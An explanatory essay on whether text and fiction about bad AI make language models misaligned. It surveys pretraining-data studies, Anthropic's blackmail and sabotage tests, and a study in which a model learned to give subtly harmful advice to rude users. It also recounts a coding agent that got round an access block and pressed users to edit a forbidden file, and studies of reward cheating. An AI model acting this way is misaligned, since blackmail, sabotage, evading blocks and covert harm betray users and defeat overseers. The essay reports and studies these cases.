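Removing the discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points, which is good evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But part of the drop may have occurred because the filtered model learned little about how an AI should behave. Tice and colleagues think this may explain why its answers on separate personality tests were closer to chance.

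Adding bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising misaligned choices by six points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposing a model to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train out. One website still reported the study under the headline *AI Learns to Be Dangerous From Stories About Dangerous AI* (Intelligibberish, 2026).

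When the researchers added the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, the model chose the misaligned answer 74 per cent of the time. After post-training it still did so 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Text added just before post-training may therefore matter more than a much larger amount of earlier text.

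The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. But those questions covered similar dangers and the same AI system had written them, so they were a weak test of whether the effect extends to unfamiliar situations. The post-training was also simpler than what large companies use. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, and models this small can't manage an email account well enough to test whether they would misuse what they find in it.

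The study's main limitation for readers interested in *2001* is that it didn't separate fiction from other text. The filter removed news, research and stories alike, and the added documents included scientific papers, lectures, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers did test fiction alone in a side experiment, but only with well-behaved AIs. They rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright stories to include a kind AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, had a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about AIs resisting temptation. That may be because much of each story is about scenery and other characters, or because the documents were closer to the test. A story like Huckleberry Finn also has few situations in which an AI could seize power but chooses not to.

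### What Anthropic found about the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail mainly on gaps in its training in good conduct. They had also considered whether that training accidentally rewarded bad conduct, or whether training in other skills had a harmful side effect.

Several results suggested that the gaps caused the misbehaviour. Better examples of good conduct reduced it, as did extra documents for the underlying model, even when the researchers left the later training unchanged. The models continued to improve when the researchers then rewarded harmless behaviour, which is evidence against accidental rewards as the cause. It is weaker evidence against a side effect of other training, because this experiment didn't include the rewards for success at coding and mathematics that might have caused the misbehaviour.

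The AI's name also made a difference. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved fairly often when the researchers called the AI in the scene Claude, and much more when they gave it a random name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story, and that its training in good conduct had become attached to the character called Claude. On this view, when the AI had another name, the model could portray it as behaving like other AIs in the training text.

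Next they tried to change what the model expected of AIs by training it on generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Misbehaviour fell, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. With a larger collection of documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

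That fall can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the same collection included the constitution documents. But in a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The AI in these stories had what the researchers call good mental health, which meant it set boundaries, coped with criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether portraying these traits caused the improvement, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

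Good fiction therefore helped Anthropic's models but did little for Tice's. Claude is much larger than Tice's models, and a larger model may be better at applying a lesson learned in one setting to another. Anthropic's stories also described how the character reached its decisions, while a story that gives Huckleberry Finn a new companion might have no need to.

Anthropic did not add or remove stories about bad AIs in any of its experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they infer this from the success of their fix, which could have worked even if the model had learned those expectations elsewhere.

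Some of this caution disappeared when the work reached the public. Anthropic said on social media that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026) by Simon Lermen, a critic of the company. That statement leaves out the gaps in Anthropic's own training, although "internet text" could still include news and research as well as fiction. The Next Web's headline then said that Claude had learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI.

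### Stories with no AI in them

*Story Imprinting* (2026), by researchers connected with the group Truthful AI, found that models may learn bad behaviour from human characters as well as AI ones. Removing the AI characters from training data might therefore not be enough to prevent it. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, all with only human characters, in which one person asks another for help with something ordinary, such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

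The researchers then had another AI system play a user who wanted advice on different subjects. When the user became rude halfway through, the fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.9 per cent for an assistant trained only on the harmless stories. The fine-tuned assistant never gave harmful advice if the user stayed polite. In one example, a user was rude about advice on a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, and the assistant recommended bypassing the breaker.

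In another experiment, with a model called Kimi-K2.6, the assistant picked up a preference that no character in its training stories had stated. The characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, but in some stories the narrator described stiff fingers and heavy air whenever spreadsheets came up. After training on those stories, the assistant chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent after training on stories in which the characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

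The assistant copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers swapped the animals in half the runs. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent. It also copied characters from universities such as Yale more readily than characters from less famous ones, though nobody had trained it to think of itself as a graduate.

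In a preliminary test, stories about AIs changed the assistant no more than stories about humans did, which makes it harder to blame AI villains in particular. If resemblance to a helpful assistant matters more than being a machine, HAL may be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is courteous and useful until the crew plan to disconnect it. Iago could be worse still. He is Othello's trusted adviser, resents being passed over for promotion, and ruins Othello with advice that sounds friendly. Frankenstein's creature also starts as a helper, secretly doing chores for the De Laceys, and later burns down their cottage. A filter for stories about AI would miss Othello, and filtering out every story with a treacherous helper would remove a large amount of literature.

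An earlier attempt to trace a model's words to its training text supports the same conclusion. Turner's post cites a case in which a model said it would prefer to stay switched on, and researchers estimated which training passages had most influenced the answer. The top passage was about HAL. But Bronson Schoen, commenting on the post, noted that the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. Even if HAL were removed from the training text, the model would still learn from millions of humans that living things try to stay alive.

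The *Story Imprinting* result also has limits. Its 100 stories made up 1.7 per cent of a small final round of training, whereas a company mixes its stories with vast amounts of other text. When the researchers diluted the stories, the assistant still picked up some simple habits, but the effect was much weaker in mixtures that resembled pretraining. In most of the experiments, the assistant was also learning to write the stories itself in reply to a request, which may tie a character's habits to the assistant more closely than a novel in the pretraining text would.

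### The case against worrying

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that writing like *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI systems turn against their makers, might bring about what it describes. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the project's reply, argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude doesn't act like the Terminator, and it seems to care about altruism and animal rights, as many people at Anthropic do, although most text on the internet comes from people who care less about them. The case of GPT-4o suggests that flattery also results from what developers reward.

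The project also expects developers to spend a growing share of their computing power on rewarding models for solving difficult problems. It thinks this could make models care about success and treat rules as obstacles, whatever they had learned from stories. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited an important file after being told not to. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block and then tried to persuade users to edit the file.

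The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this account better than it fits a film plot, because the agents were trying to get credit for an exercise. No famous story has that plot, but many research papers describe AIs that cheat on tests.

Researchers at Anthropic had already tested what such papers might do. They trained Claude on invented documents, some saying that Claude often cheats to get rewards and others saying that it never does. Training on the first kind made cheating more likely. But AI Futures Project points out that the researchers used a high concentration of these documents, and that even simple post-training in good conduct removed most of the effect.

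The newer experiments partly address this, since the benefit of good documents survived later training in both Tice's and Kutasov's work. Post-training therefore doesn't erase everything that came before it. The AI Futures Project's argument is also about how models behave most of the time, while self-fulfilling misalignment is mainly a worry about situations that post-training missed. In those situations, a model that is otherwise an excellent assistant could still follow a plot it learned earlier in training.

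Yet post-training may have the same effect as the good documents. Tice and colleagues also gave their questions to OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two freely available models of about the same size. With the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, these chose the misaligned answer 8 and 13 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Tice's best model trained on ordinary text plus good documents. The OLMo models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but they did well without any specially written documents about virtuous AIs.

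Lermen accepts that models learn from the characters in their training text, but he doubts that Anthropic has shown that AI characters caused the blackmail. In the discussion below his essay, he offers two other explanations. The model may have copied stories about people, such as an employee who blackmails his boss to keep his job, especially since the test made the affair an obvious thing to use for blackmail. Or rewards for solving problems may have given the model a weak tendency to seek power, and blackmail looked like a way to gain some. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have masked the cause even if stories about bad AIs were not that cause. He also notes that examples of ethical advice worked better than the stories, which would be surprising if bad stories were the whole problem.

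A commenter replied that the best cure doesn't have to match the cause. If a small change in what the model learned about AIs still affects its behaviour after post-training, then pretraining matters, and stories about bad AIs become a plausible cause. This seems right, and it makes Anthropic's explanation possible. But it doesn't rule out Lermen's, and the result of *Story Imprinting* makes his disgruntled-employee explanation more plausible than it was in May.

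Lermen's more general objection is that a very capable AI wouldn't need stories, because it could work out for itself why power is useful. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made a similar point, that machines in fiction often misbehave because it helps them achieve their goals, and real ones might do so for the same reason. If so, removing the stories would at best delay the problem. But today's models aren't that capable, and a bad habit in a weaker model could still matter if companies use that model to help train the next one.

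### Who should do something about it

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that writers shouldn't stop writing about dangerous AI. After Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked for a disclaimer, Turner added one saying that pessimists should keep sharing their views, and that keeping quiet would make little difference among trillions of words. An experiment by Tice and colleagues supports his point about volume. During pretraining, they added about five billion tokens, or pieces of words, from documents about AI behaving badly, and misaligned choices rose by six points. That is roughly as much text as 50,000 copies of *Frankenstein*. A famous character such as HAL appears in far more text than one book, because people also review, quote and joke about it, but no living author can withdraw that text.

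Lermen thinks Anthropic would be responsible even if the theory were true, because the company chooses what to train on. He finds the theory a little too convenient for a company that builds AI, since it can make critics and novelists look responsible for what the company's product does. Anthropic hasn't blamed them, but Lermen complains that many people online concluded they were to blame and that the company didn't correct this.

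Developers could filter stories about evil machines out of the training data. Lermen weakly favours this, though he would keep serious arguments about why an AI might seek power. Developers could also leave the stories in and label them as bad examples. Transformer also reports a case for removing descriptions of security measures. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a misbehaving model would then have to work out how to get past those measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that somebody notices.

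Another option is to add good examples to the training data, which is the approach with the best evidence so far. AI Futures Project says that if one prophecy can make a model bad, another should be able to make it good, though it would rather nobody had to rely on this. It compares a superintelligence that depends on details of its pretraining to a locked self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, with the passengers begging everyone not to mention Death Valley.

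### An experiment on fiction alone

None of these studies shows how much of a model's bad behaviour comes from fiction about AI. An experiment that could show it would pretrain five versions of the same model. The first would learn from ordinary text. For each of the others, the researchers would remove one kind of text and replace it with the same amount of neutral text:

- fiction in which AIs turn on people
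- news, research and essays about AIs doing so
- fiction in which trusted human helpers turn on the people they serve
- unrelated fiction

All five models would then go through the same full post-training, including rewards for coding and mathematics, and be tested on scenarios that the post-training had not covered. If stories about AI villains matter, the model trained without them should behave better than the one trained without unrelated fiction. If human characters matter as much, removing stories about treacherous human helpers should work about as well. If neither change makes a difference but removing the safety research does, that would suggest the research contributes more to bad behaviour than the fiction does.

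The researchers would need to train each version several times, because two runs on the same text can turn out differently. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their small models at about $35,000, so four runs of each version would cost about $700,000. Models good enough to handle a company's email would cost far more, and probably only a large developer could pay for them. The developer should promise in advance to publish the result, since the experiment might show that its own post-training was mostly at fault.
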